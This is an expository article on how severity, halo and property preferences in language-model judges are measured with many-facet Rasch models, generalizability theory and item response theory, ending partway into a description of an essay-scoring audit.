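# Severity, halo and preferences in language model judges: how they are measured and how stable they are

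## What a judge model does, and what would make its habits traits

A language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to score a piece of work or choose the better of two. Developers use judges to compare the outputs of other models, since a judge can score a large test set without human annotators. Examiners also use them. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, review a year of using AI judges in their company's assessments of pupils' writing. Universities are exploring ways to relieve the pressure on markers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). Judges also help to train models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) links the growing interest in scoring against a rubric to its usefulness for training in fields where answers are hard to check.

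Human examiners differ in how harshly they mark, and psychologists have studied these differences since the 1920s. Language models differ in similar ways, but it is much less clear whether a model's marking habits are lasting traits or depend on the prompt, task and model version used to measure them.

### Scores, choices and rewards

In the simplest arrangement, the judge model gives a single response one score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and instructs it to write an analysis, then give one whole-number rating from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Under an analytic rubric, the model instead scores each criterion separately. Separate scores are needed to check whether the marks for accuracy and clarity move together more than they should.

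In a comparison, the prompt contains two responses and the judge names the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links comparisons with collecting preferences, and single scores with work that needs calibrated absolute marks, such as grading and giving feedback to students.

A reward model works without a rubric. Developers fine-tune an existing language model on pairs of responses, one of which somebody has marked as better, until it outputs a higher number for the better one. That number can be used to train another model. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the training data determine a reward model's criteria. A prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt and can be used for different tasks, but its outputs may shift with the prompt's wording, the order of the responses and random sampling.

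The form of a judge's output limits which habits can be detected. If a judge takes one point off everything it scores, its marks for single essays will be a point too low, but in a comparison both responses lose the point and the same one wins. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, because its training only requires that the better response get the higher number. So severity can be detected only in absolute scores, whereas a preference for long answers can show up in all three kinds of output.

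### Same ranking, different grades

In this invented example, three judges mark the same four essays on a scale from 1 to 6, where each point is a full grade and 4 is the pass mark.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Essay 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Essay 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Essay 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Judges A and B rank the essays in the same order, and the correlation between their scores is exactly 1. But they never give an essay the same grade, and essay 3 passes with A and fails with B. Judge C reverses A's top two essays, which lowers its correlation with A to 0.8, but it passes the same students as A. If B replaced A because of its higher correlation, one more student would fail.

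The table doesn't show whether B is harsh or A is lenient. Determining that requires a reference, such as the marks of a trusted panel. Using a different panel would change each judge's severity but not the one-grade gap between A and B.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes describes two human raters much like A and B, who marked essays for a test of German as a foreign language. Raters 13 and 03 marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale and chose the same level for five. Rater 03 gave the other 16 a higher level than Rater 13 did, six times by two levels. The correlation between their ratings was a moderate 0.66. Both were specialists who had been trained and monitored. Eckes cites several studies in which even extensive training did not make raters interchangeable.

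### The rater effects and where they come from

The terms for these differences are about a century old. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces "halo" to Edward Thorndike's research of 1920, "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929 and "severe" to Ford in 1931. It also found that researchers did not agree on what the terms meant. In more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977, some took leniency to mean scores above what the performance deserved, and others took it to mean an average above the middle of the scale. By the second definition, a fair examiner with an excellent class counts as lenient. Here, severity means a rater's tendency to score lower than a stated reference for work of the same quality, and leniency means the opposite.

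Halo is correlation among a rater's scores on separate criteria beyond what the work itself explains. This excess is hard to isolate because some correlation is legitimate. People who organise an essay well often spell well too, for example. Saal and colleagues take from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson a distinction between a strong and a weak reading of halo. On the strong reading, an overall impression changes the mark on a criterion even though the rater had enough information to judge it separately. On the weak reading, the rater relies on the overall impression only where the evidence is ambiguous. Correlations among scores are not enough to distinguish the two, so testing the strong reading requires an experiment.

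Comparisons of halo also depend on the statistic used. In a study that Saal and colleagues summarise, police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form, and the researchers computed halo in four ways. Correlations among the criteria favoured one form, two other statistics favoured the other, and a principal-component analysis, which looks for a few common factors behind many scores, showed no difference. A claim that one judge has more halo than another therefore means little unless it names the statistic.

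Scale compression means scoring weak work too high and strong work too low, so that scores span less of the scale. If judge A's marks in the table were correct, a judge that gave the four essays 5, 5, 4 and 4 would have the right average, and so no overall severity, but it would score the best essay too low and the worst too high. Older writers often called this central tendency. Saal and colleagues use that term only for scores that cluster around the midpoint, and use "range restriction" for scores that cluster anywhere on the scale, including near the top.

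Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested a way to detect it, including practice and fatigue effects. A language model with fixed parameters does not tire, but users can still see scores drift when the provider changes the system behind a name or when they move to its successor. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on tests of AI use, recommends monitoring raters for drift. It follows earlier frameworks that treat an automated scorer as another rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness must be demonstrated.

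A property preference is how much a judge's choice shifts toward a response that has more of one property, such as length, when other measured properties are held equal. They are held equal because longer answers often contain more that is correct, so a judge that picks them may be right. The nearest human counterpart is Eckes's report that experienced raters fell into types. Some emphasized vocabulary and syntax, others correctness or fluency, although all of them worked from routine criteria.

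Statistical tools for these effects came later than their names. In 1994, George Engelhard applied the many-facet Rasch model to essay raters. The model places the quality of work, the severity of raters and the difficulty of criteria on one scale. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, catalogued 75 years of such effects and explained how to measure five of them with the model; a second part followed in 2004. The five include randomness, and severity that varies from one group or criterion to another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, draws on this line of work to treat language models as raters, reasoning that raters who correlate equally well with a criterion can still differ in severity.

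### A bias that every judge shares

Each of these effects can be common to all judges, and a comparison among judges will then miss it. If all raters are too generous by the same amount, for example, the comparison shows no difference between them. Saal and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which half the raters score high and half score low. The overall average can then land on the midpoint, so nothing looks wrong, while an analysis of the differences between raters shows a large effect. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give a related warning about reliability statistics, which is that raters can be highly consistent with one another and still share a systematic bias.

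Much of the news about AI marking concerns shared bias. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a study led from Cambridge, describes three models that all pulled marks toward the middle and scored longer essays higher. These shared biases are a good reason to worry about AI marking, but they do not show that any of the three models has traits that set it apart from the others. They also limit what a panel of judges can do, because averaging the judges' scores cancels biases that point in opposite directions but not the ones they share. Detecting a shared error requires essays that already have trusted scores from outside the panel.

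A trait here is a difference between judges that persists when the run, prompt, task, model version or fine-tuning changes.

### How a judge comes to be

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue text but follows marking instructions unreliably, so developers fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example instructions paired with good responses. Preference training usually comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Developers can fit a reward model to these pairs and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before this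 training began.

Both routes keep the trained model close to its starting point, and the mathematics gives some reason to expect early habits to survive. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal result of reward training as

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula keeps the starting model's probability as a factor. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to give an essay a 3 as a 4. Training makes the 4 more likely than the 3 only if $\beta$ times the extra reward for a 4 exceeds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.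 The formula therefore makes it plausible that the starting model's habits persist through training, but a strong enough reward can overturn them.

### One claim in three parts

The strong form of the claim is that each judge model has its own severity, halo and property preferences, which pretraining sets and fine-tuning hardly changes. Two lines of research lend some support to this claim. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) conclude in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit differences in values from the models they start from.

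Itzhak and colleagues studied effects such as framing, where a model may favour a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". Christian and colleagues studied how reward models rank single words as answers to questions about the greatest or the worst thing ever. Neither group measured severity or halo, so applying their findings to essay marking is an extrapolation, though perhaps a reasonable one.

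The claim also combines three statements, some of which can be true without the others: judges differ consistently, the differences originate in pretraining, and fine-tuning hardly changes them. Two judges might differ consistently in severity because their developers fine-tuned them on differently marked examples, rather than because of anything in pretraining. A difference might originate in pretraining but disappear after a little fine-tuning on well-marked essays. It might also reverse when someone rewrites the rubric, in which case the judges do not differ consistently. And fine-tuning might fail to change a habit that all models share, which is not a difference between judges.

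A consistent difference in how a judge scores is enough to justify correcting its scores with an anchor set (a fixed set of work with trusted scores), regardless of where the difference came from. A developer who hopes to train the difference away needs to know whether fine-tuning changes it. Its origin matters mostly to someone choosing a base model.

Itzhak and colleagues separate latent bias, the internal patterns that a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, the way those patterns appear in outputs. The claim that a judge's habits are traits has to be tested on observed scores, because those are the scores students receive. Appealing to latent bias makes the claim too hard to refute, since a defender can always answer that the bias is still there after fine-tuning changes the judge's scores.

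### Five tests

Each test changes one thing and asks whether the difference between two judges is still there.

| What changes | If the difference disappears, it probably came from |
|---|---|
| The run, with the same prompt and the same work | Randomness in sampling |
| The wording of the rubric | How each model responds to one phrasing |
| The task, for example from essays to mathematics solutions | The kind of work |
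| The version, when a successor replaces a model | Something the developer changed between versions |
| The fine-tuning, on the same base model | The fine-tuning data or method |

Repeated runs are the easiest test to pass, and passing it shows little, since a judge can give the same wrong mark every time. A reworded rubric is a harder test, even when the change is slight. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports that models tend to pick score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, so reordering the options can change the marks while the criteria stay the same.

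The difference between two judges can also keep its direction but change in size. If judge B graded one grade lower than judge A under the old rubric and half a grade lower under a new one, B would still be more severe, but adding a full grade to its scores would now make it too lenient. Evidence that the order of judges is stable supports a trait in a loose sense, but a fixed correction also requires the size of the difference to be stable.

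Comparing a judge model with its successor does not easily show whether its habits come from pretraining or fine-tuning. If the scores change, an outsider cannot identify the cause without knowing whether the developer pretrained a new base model or only changed the fine-tuning. A habit that persists is just as hard to trace, because the developer may have reused the old fine-tuning data.

To test where a model's habits come from, Itzhak and colleagues use a method they call cross-tuning, in which they fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets and compare the four combinations. Models that share fine-tuning data should resemble each other if a habit comes from the data, while models that share a base should do so if it comes from the base model. They repeat the training with three random seeds because two runs on identical data can differ through the order of the examples and the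 starting values of new parameters.

Even if a habit clearly followed the base model, the cause could be the model's pretraining text, size or architecture. Two base models usually differ in more than their pretraining text, and the study's main pair, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in all three. Pretraining one architecture on different collections of text would separate these causes, but Itzhak and colleagues set that experiment aside as too costly.

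## How the two measurement models separate the rater from the work

In Thomas Eckes's chapter for the Council of Europe, Rater 10 and Rater 14 gave German essays almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5. But Rater 14 was the third most severe of the 18 raters, and Rater 10 was the fifth most lenient. Their averages were close because Rater 10 had weaker essays to mark. Eckes estimates that on essays of average quality, Rater 10 would have averaged 3.94 and Rater 14 3.15.

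An average mark mixes the severity of the rater with the quality of the work. The many-facet Rasch model separates them by estimating a severity for each rater. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between raters, without giving a figure for any one rater. It also predicts how reliable the scores would be with more raters or repeats.

### The odds of the next score up

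Georg Rasch's original model was for questions with right and wrong answers. It sets the log odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Essay marks have more than two values, so the many-facet model applies the same rule to each pair of neighbouring scores. Suppose a judge is going to give an essay either a 3 or a 2. A better essay raises the odds of the 3. A more severe judge lowers them, and so does a harder criterion or a harder step from 2 to 3. On the log-odds scale these influences simply add and subtract:

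$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \beta_i - \tau_k$$

Here $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ the score $k$ on criterion $i$. The essay's quality is $\theta_n$, the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$, the criterion's difficulty is $\beta_i$, and the threshold between scores $k-1$ and $k$ is $\tau_k$. All four are in logits. Sunkavalli also subtracts a term for the repetition, because each judge in that audit scored each essay three times.

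We can compare two judges on the same essay and criterion by subtracting one judge's equation from the other's. Quality, criterion difficulty and threshold cancel, which leaves only the difference between the two severities. If one judge is two logits more severe, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, whether the essay is good or bad.

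The probability of a score comes from multiplying the odds of each step up from the lowest score. In an invented example, the scale runs from 1 to 4 with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, the essay has quality 1 and the criterion has difficulty 0. The lenient judge has severity −1 and the severe judge has severity 1. Quality minus severity is 2 for the lenient judge, so the log odds of the three steps are 4, 2 and 0. For the severe judge the difference is 0, so the log odds are 2, 0 and −2.

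| Score | Lenient judge: weight | Probability | Severe judge: weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .001 | 1 | .06 |
| 2 | $e^{4}$ = 54.6 | .06 | $e^{2}$ = 7.4 | .44 |
| 3 | $e^{4+2}$ = 403.4 | .47 | $e^{2+0}$ = 7.4 | .44 |
| 4 | $e^{4+2+0}$ = 403.4 | .47 | $e^{2+0-2}$ = 1 | .06 |

Dividing each weight by the sum of its column (862.5 and 16.8) gives the probabilities. If 3 is the pass mark, the essay has a 94% chance of passing with the lenient judge and a 50% chance with the severe one. Its expected mark is 3.40 with the lenient judge and 2.50 with the severe one.

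For a much better essay, of quality 4, the expected marks are 3.95 and 3.71. The judges still differ in severity by two logits, but the gap between their expected marks has shrunk from 0.90 to 0.24 because both marks are close to the top of the scale. So even if a judge's severity never changes, adding a fixed number of marks will over-correct some essays and under-correct others.

Eckes uses the same calculation to correct candidates' results. One candidate's ratings averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. Raters of average severity would be expected to give the same candidate a mean of 4.84, which rounds to level 5.

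### Zero points and shared essays

The equation contains only differences, so the scores cannot determine where zero lies. Adding one logit to the quality of every essay and to the severity of every judge leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so the researcher has to choose a zero. Eckes set the raters' average severity to zero, so each estimate is relative to the group, and adding a few very lenient raters would make everyone else look harsher. Sunkavalli gave the pooled human scores a severity of zero, so each judge's estimate is its distance from the human marks. Setting the judges' own average to zero instead left their order unchanged.

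Raters must also share some work, directly or through other raters. Suppose judges 1 and 2 mark one pile of essays and judges 3 and 4 mark another. If the first pile gets lower marks, the first pair may be harsher or their essays may be worse. The model cannot distinguish these explanations, because raising the judges' severity and the essays' quality in one pile by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. One essay marked by all four judges is enough to connect the piles, though the link is imprecise. In Eckes's data the link was Rater 06, who marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without that rater the panel would split into three groups, and nobody could compare severities between them.

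This problem is easy to avoid with language models. All 12 judges in Sunkavalli's audit scored all 977 essays, so the difference between two judges' plain averages already measures the gap in their severity. The measurement model put the judges in the same order as the plain averages. In a design like that, the model adds a check on whether one severity per judge describes the scores well.

### What fit statistics detect

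Once the severities and qualities are estimated, the model gives an expected score and a variance for every mark. In the example, the severe judge's mark for the essay has an expected score of 2.50 and a variance of 0.49, or a standard deviation of 0.70. If that judge gave the essay a 4, the mark would be 1.5 points above expectation, or 2.1 standard deviations. Eckes treats anything beyond 2 standard deviations as significantly unexpected.

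Two averages summarise these surprises for each rater. Outfit is the mean of the squared standardized residuals, so a few wild marks can raise it sharply. Infit divides the sum of the squared raw residuals by the sum of the variances that the model predicts:

$$\text{infit}_j = \frac{\sum (x - e)^2}{\sum w}$$

where $x$ is the observed mark, $e$ the expected mark and $w$ the predicted variance. Both statistics should be close to 1. Higher values mean that a rater is more erratic than the model expects, and lower values mean that the marks are too predictable. A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. Eckes's raters had infit values between 0.75 and 1.39.

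A rater can fit the model well and still give the wrong marks. A rater who is two logits too harsh with every essay can fit perfectly, because the severity estimate absorbs the harshness.

Sunkavalli's judges had infit values from .11 to .78. At .11, a judge's marks vary around the model's predictions by only about a ninth of the expected amount. The model assumes that a judge's marks on separate criteria are independent after accounting for quality, severity and difficulty. These judges wrote all five criterion scores in a single reply, so the scores were probably not independent. Sunkavalli interprets the low values as strong local dependence, a breach of this assumption. Eckes lists other possible causes of low values, including raters who avoid the ends of the scale and raters who copy each other, so infit alone cannot identify the cause.

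Eckes explains that dependence between ratings makes the standard errors too small, stretches the range of the estimates and makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Sunkavalli therefore calls the model a "descriptive projection" and checks the severity results against plain averages. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole essays 1,000 times, which keeps the dependent scores together. The size of a logit also depended on the estimation method. The two methods used put the judges in the same order, but one gave a more compressed scale, so comparing severities across studies in logits is risky. Score points are safer when the studies use the same rating scale.

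The standard model also gives each rater only one severity value. A judge with scale compression is harsh on strong work and lenient on weak work, and a single value hides both tendencies by averaging them. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from April 2026, adds separate thresholds for each rater. In simulations and real essay ratings, leaving these out biased the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds.

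In a Rasch analysis, a panel of language models can separate summaries very reliably along a scale that only partly matches the one human raters use. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model separately to 17 open-weight language models and eight human raters, using 1,600 news summaries scored on four criteria. The language models told the summaries apart with a reliability of .948 and the humans with .859, though having twice as many raters would explain much of that gap. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only .37. The rank correlation rose to .69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models.

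### Splitting the variance

Classical test theory treats a mark as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used it to compare human and language model raters on an exam in Chinese. Unlike the Rasch model, generalizability theory works directly on the marks and treats the distance between neighbouring marks as equal across the scale.

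Sunkavalli's audit gives a complete set of variance components for total scores on a Brazilian school-leaving essay, marked from 0 to 1,000. "Prompt" here means the question the students answered, not the instructions to the judge.

| Component | What it measures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Differences in average score between essay questions | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | Differences between essays on the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
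| Judge | Differences in severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by prompt | Severity that changes with the question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | A judge's particular view of one essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | Changes when the same judge scores the same essay again | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The estimates start with the repetition component, at the bottom of the table. This is the variance among a judge's three repeated scores for the same essay, which averages 1,877 across judges and essays. Averaging the three scores leaves a third of that variance, about 626, in each mean. After the effects of essay, judge and question are removed, the means have a variance of about 4,097. Subtracting 626 gives the judge-by-essay component, 3,471. Similar subtractions give the larger components.

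This only works because the judges scored the same work more than once. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six text-encoding networks and four scoring methods, but had only one score for each combination, so its analysis could not separate the highest-order interaction from random error. Similarly, if each judge scored each essay only once, a study could not separate a judge's consistent tendency to score a particular essay high or low from random variation.

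### Two coefficients and their errors

A judge's severity counts as error when a score is compared with a pass mark, but not when one judge ranks all the essays. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using generalizability theory with language models, recommends the generalizability coefficient for ranking and correlation, and the dependability coefficient, phi, for cut scores and comparisons with human averages. The generalizability coefficient is called relative because its error term leaves out the components that shift all scores together.

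With prompt plus essay as the object measured, and $n_j$ judges who each score every essay $n_r$ times, the formulas are:

$$\text{relative} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{jp}+\sigma^2_{je}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_j n_r}}$$

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{work}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{j}+\sigma^2_{jp}+\sigma^2_{je}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_j n_r}}$$

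The work variance is 836 + 13,716 = 14,552. The subscripts stand for judge ($j$), judge by prompt ($jp$), judge by essay ($je$) and repetition ($r$).

For one judge scoring once, the relative error is 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 5,593, so the relative coefficient is 14,552 / 20,145 = .72. Adding severity brings the error to 9,641, and phi is 14,552 / 24,193 = .60. The relative coefficient applies only if the same judge scores all the essays. If a school sends each essay to a different, randomly chosen model, some students get a harsh judge and others a lenient one, so even the ranking has a reliability of .60.

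A decision study predicts the reliability of an untried design by putting other values of $n_j$ and $n_r$ into the formulas.

| Design | Error variance for phi | Phi | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one score | 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 9,641 | .60 | 98 |
| One judge, five scores | 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877/5 = 8,139 | .64 | 90 |
| Five judges, one score each | 9,641/5 = 1,928 | .88 | 44 |

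The last column is the square root of the error variance. Both larger designs use five scores per essay. A panel of five judges divides every component of the error variance by five, whereas repeating one judge five times divides only the repetition variance, 1,877, and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. Even with unlimited repeats, phi for one judge would not rise above 14,552 / 22,316 = .65.

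The .88 describes only how well five judges would reproduce the average of all judges like these, which includes their shared bias. Across the 12 judges, the average score was about 88 points below the human reference.

Treating the 12 judges as a random sample is also questionable. Six are Anthropic models, three of them successive versions of Sonnet, and it isn't obvious what population the 12 represent. The sample is also too small to estimate the judge variance precisely. If the judges are independent and their severities are normally distributed, the estimate of 4,048 is compatible with a true variance anywhere from about 2,000 to 11,700. That puts phi for one judge scoring once between .46 and .66.

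The label "judge" can also mislead because the component includes the effects of whatever the study held constant. The judge component in this table comes from one set of scoring instructions, so it includes any severity that would disappear if someone reworded them. A large judge component is therefore not yet evidence of a stable trait of the judge.

### Why one judge can have a phi above .80

The same audit reports phi of at least .80 for nine of its judges after a single score, and for the other three after two. These figures come from a different formula:

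$$\phi_j(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep},j}/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of repeats and $\sigma^2_{\text{rep},j}$ is the repetition variance of that judge alone. With the average repetition variance, one score gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = .88.

The formula leaves out the 4,048 for severity and the 3,716 for how much a judge's severity varies with particular questions and essays. This is legitimate for a fixed judge, because its severity is the same in every score and those variations would mostly recur, so neither makes its scores less repeatable. The .88 estimates how well a second score from the same judge would match the first, while the .60 estimates how well a score from a different judge would match it. The higher figure measures consistency, not accuracy, so it isn't evidence that a student would get the right mark. Sunkavalli's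 most severe judge scored 189 points below the human reference, yet it was among the nine that needed only one score.

### Repeats that carry little new information

When a language model with fixed parameters scores the same text twice under the same instructions, any change in its score comes mostly from the random choice of words. The user controls this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

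Sunkavalli collected the main scores at temperature 0.7 and repeated part of the study at 0. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the repetition variance came from the temperature setting, and one judge became deterministic at 0. The 1,877 in the table is therefore partly a result of the temperature chosen. But changing the temperature moved average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 judges tested.

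Lowering the temperature makes a judge look more reliable without changing how it evaluates the work. Cong and colleagues used temperature 0 and point out that changing the random seed at that setting would not produce independent scores. Ten runs of the same judge on the same work would give identical scores simply because the temperature is 0.

Repeats are not independent at higher temperatures either. After removing essay quality and overall severity, two scores from the same judge for the same essay still share that judge's tendency to score that question and that essay high or low. The variance components in the table give a correlation of 3,716 / 5,593, or .66, between their remaining errors. Averaging three independent ratings would cut the relative error variance from 5,593 to 1,864, but averaging three repeats from one judge cuts it only to 4,342. Treating the repeats as three separate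 ratings would therefore greatly overstate the precision of an analysis, which is why Sunkavalli computed the fit statistics from the first repetition alone.

### The graded response model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, use a relative of the Rasch model to study changes in wording. Their graded response model gives the probability of scoring at least $k$:

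$$P(Y_{pn} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-a_p(\theta_n - b_{pk})\big)}$$

Here $p$ is one version of the scoring prompt, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the work as the judge perceives it, and $b_{pk}$ is the threshold for score $k$. The new parameter, the discrimination $a_p$, sets how sharply the probability rises as quality passes the threshold. Half a unit above the threshold, the probability is .62 when discrimination is 1 and .82 when it is 3. Half a unit below, the probabilities are .38 and .18, respectively.

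Choi and colleagues rejected a Rasch-family model because it requires equal discrimination for every prompt, which they consider too restrictive. Their objection is reasonable, but without that requirement, the difference in severity between two judges can depend on the quality of the work. Suppose the two discriminations just given belonged to two judges with the same threshold. The judge with the higher discrimination would be more generous with the better work and harsher with the worse, so neither judge would be more severe overall. In the Rasch model, the severity gap is the same for all work, which lets Eckes compare raters regardless of which essays they marked. A claim that each judge has its own severity therefore calls for a test of equal discrimination before relying on the severity estimates.

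The study used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. It fitted a separate model for each judge, treating the four versions as test questions, and took two statistics from each model.

For each of the four prompt versions, the researchers measure how much estimated quality varies among pieces of work that received the same score, then average this over the scores. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. The researchers accept values up to 0.10, a convention from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology. Marginal reliability, $\rho$, is the variance of the quality estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the estimates' average uncertainty. They require at least 0.7, a convention from psychological testing.

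None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o did well on the relevance of summaries, with a $C_V$ of 0.05 and a $\rho$ of 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Flash was steady on the factual consistency of summaries, with a $C_V$ of 0.07, but its $\rho$ was only 0.55. On images, its $\rho$ was above 0.9 on every criterion, but its $C_V$ ranged from 1.00 to 1.32. Small edits to the instructions can evidently matter a lot for some tasks, although $C_V$ is a rough measure here because it is based on four versions of the instructions.

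The method is much less useful for detecting severity, because it fixes each judge's quality scale separately by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If two judges ranked all work identically but one always graded it a full grade lower, their thresholds would carry different labels, but the estimates of quality would be the same. Both judges would therefore get the same results on the two tests.

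### Coefficients that describe the essays

Choi and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. When every judge does poorly on one criterion, the criterion or the set of replies is a more likely cause than a separate inability in each judge. GPT-4o's reliability also rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one.

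Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains why such cut-offs mislead. Reliability compares the variance of quality with the variance of error, so it falls when the work is all of similar quality, even if the judge is just as accurate. In the audit, halving the work variance to 7,276 would lower phi for one judge scoring once from .60 to 7,276 / 16,917 = .43, with the same judges and the same 98-point error. Sunkavalli cautions that the published shares depend on the selection of essays, which were a stratified sample on only eight questions.

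Zhu's main experiment tests KR-20, an older coefficient that measures how closely the items on a yes-or-no checklist vary together. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, almost always by crediting an answer with something it did not contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have appeared just as unreliable.

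That near-equality was partly luck. Scattering the same number of errors at random would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but this judge's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it again. Even without that coincidence, KR-20 could not be used to estimate the judge's share of the error, because one judge working from one prompt provides no variation between scorers. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied.

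The other two statistics differ from the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, though they can look like it. One is a version of phi for a given pass mark. It is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it need not equal the accuracy. With a pass mark of five items, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers, but this phi was only 0.600, and it was even lower, at 0.543, for the error-free verdicts. The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treats the ten items as a sample from a longer checklist, so even a perfect scorer gets a lower value because of the items left out. It was 0.78 for the error-free verdicts.

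Zhu tested one judge on artificial answers to 13 usable questions, so the error rates may not apply to real essays, but the argument about what the coefficients measure does not depend on those rates. Zhu recommends also computing each coefficient on correct verdicts, where they exist, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. Without correct verdicts, researchers can learn about the scorer only by varying it.

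Zhu proposes doing this by having the judge score the same answers under several wordings of the instructions. Repeating one wording would not be enough, because in a small pilot the judge gave identical scores twice, and the resulting reliability of 1.00 does not measure the judge's quality. In a simulation of a judge whose scores change only with the wording, the proposed design recovered the wording variance on average and gave a mean phi of .865. But with only three wordings, phi ranged from .67 to .99 in the middle 90% of the simulated studies. Three wordings can show that a judge's severity depends on its instructions, but they are far too few to measure the size of the effect.

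## Severity when many judges score the same work

In the audit that supplied the variance components above, Sunkavalli had 12 language models score the same 977 Brazilian essays. The harshest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient on a 1,000-point scale, yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human marks. Researchers who used smaller samples reached milder conclusions. Much of that disagreement comes from the human raters, whose average severities were almost the same in one study and noticeably different in another.

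### How the audit worked

The Brazilian essays come from Essay-BR, a public collection of practice essays for the national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. Sunkavalli took up to 125 essays on each of the eight most common questions, left out those under 50 words, and stratified the sample by human mark. An essay can earn up to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five criteria. The English essays come from ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset. The audit used 350 essays from each of ASAP sets 1, 2, 7 and 8, and each set has its own rubric and scale.

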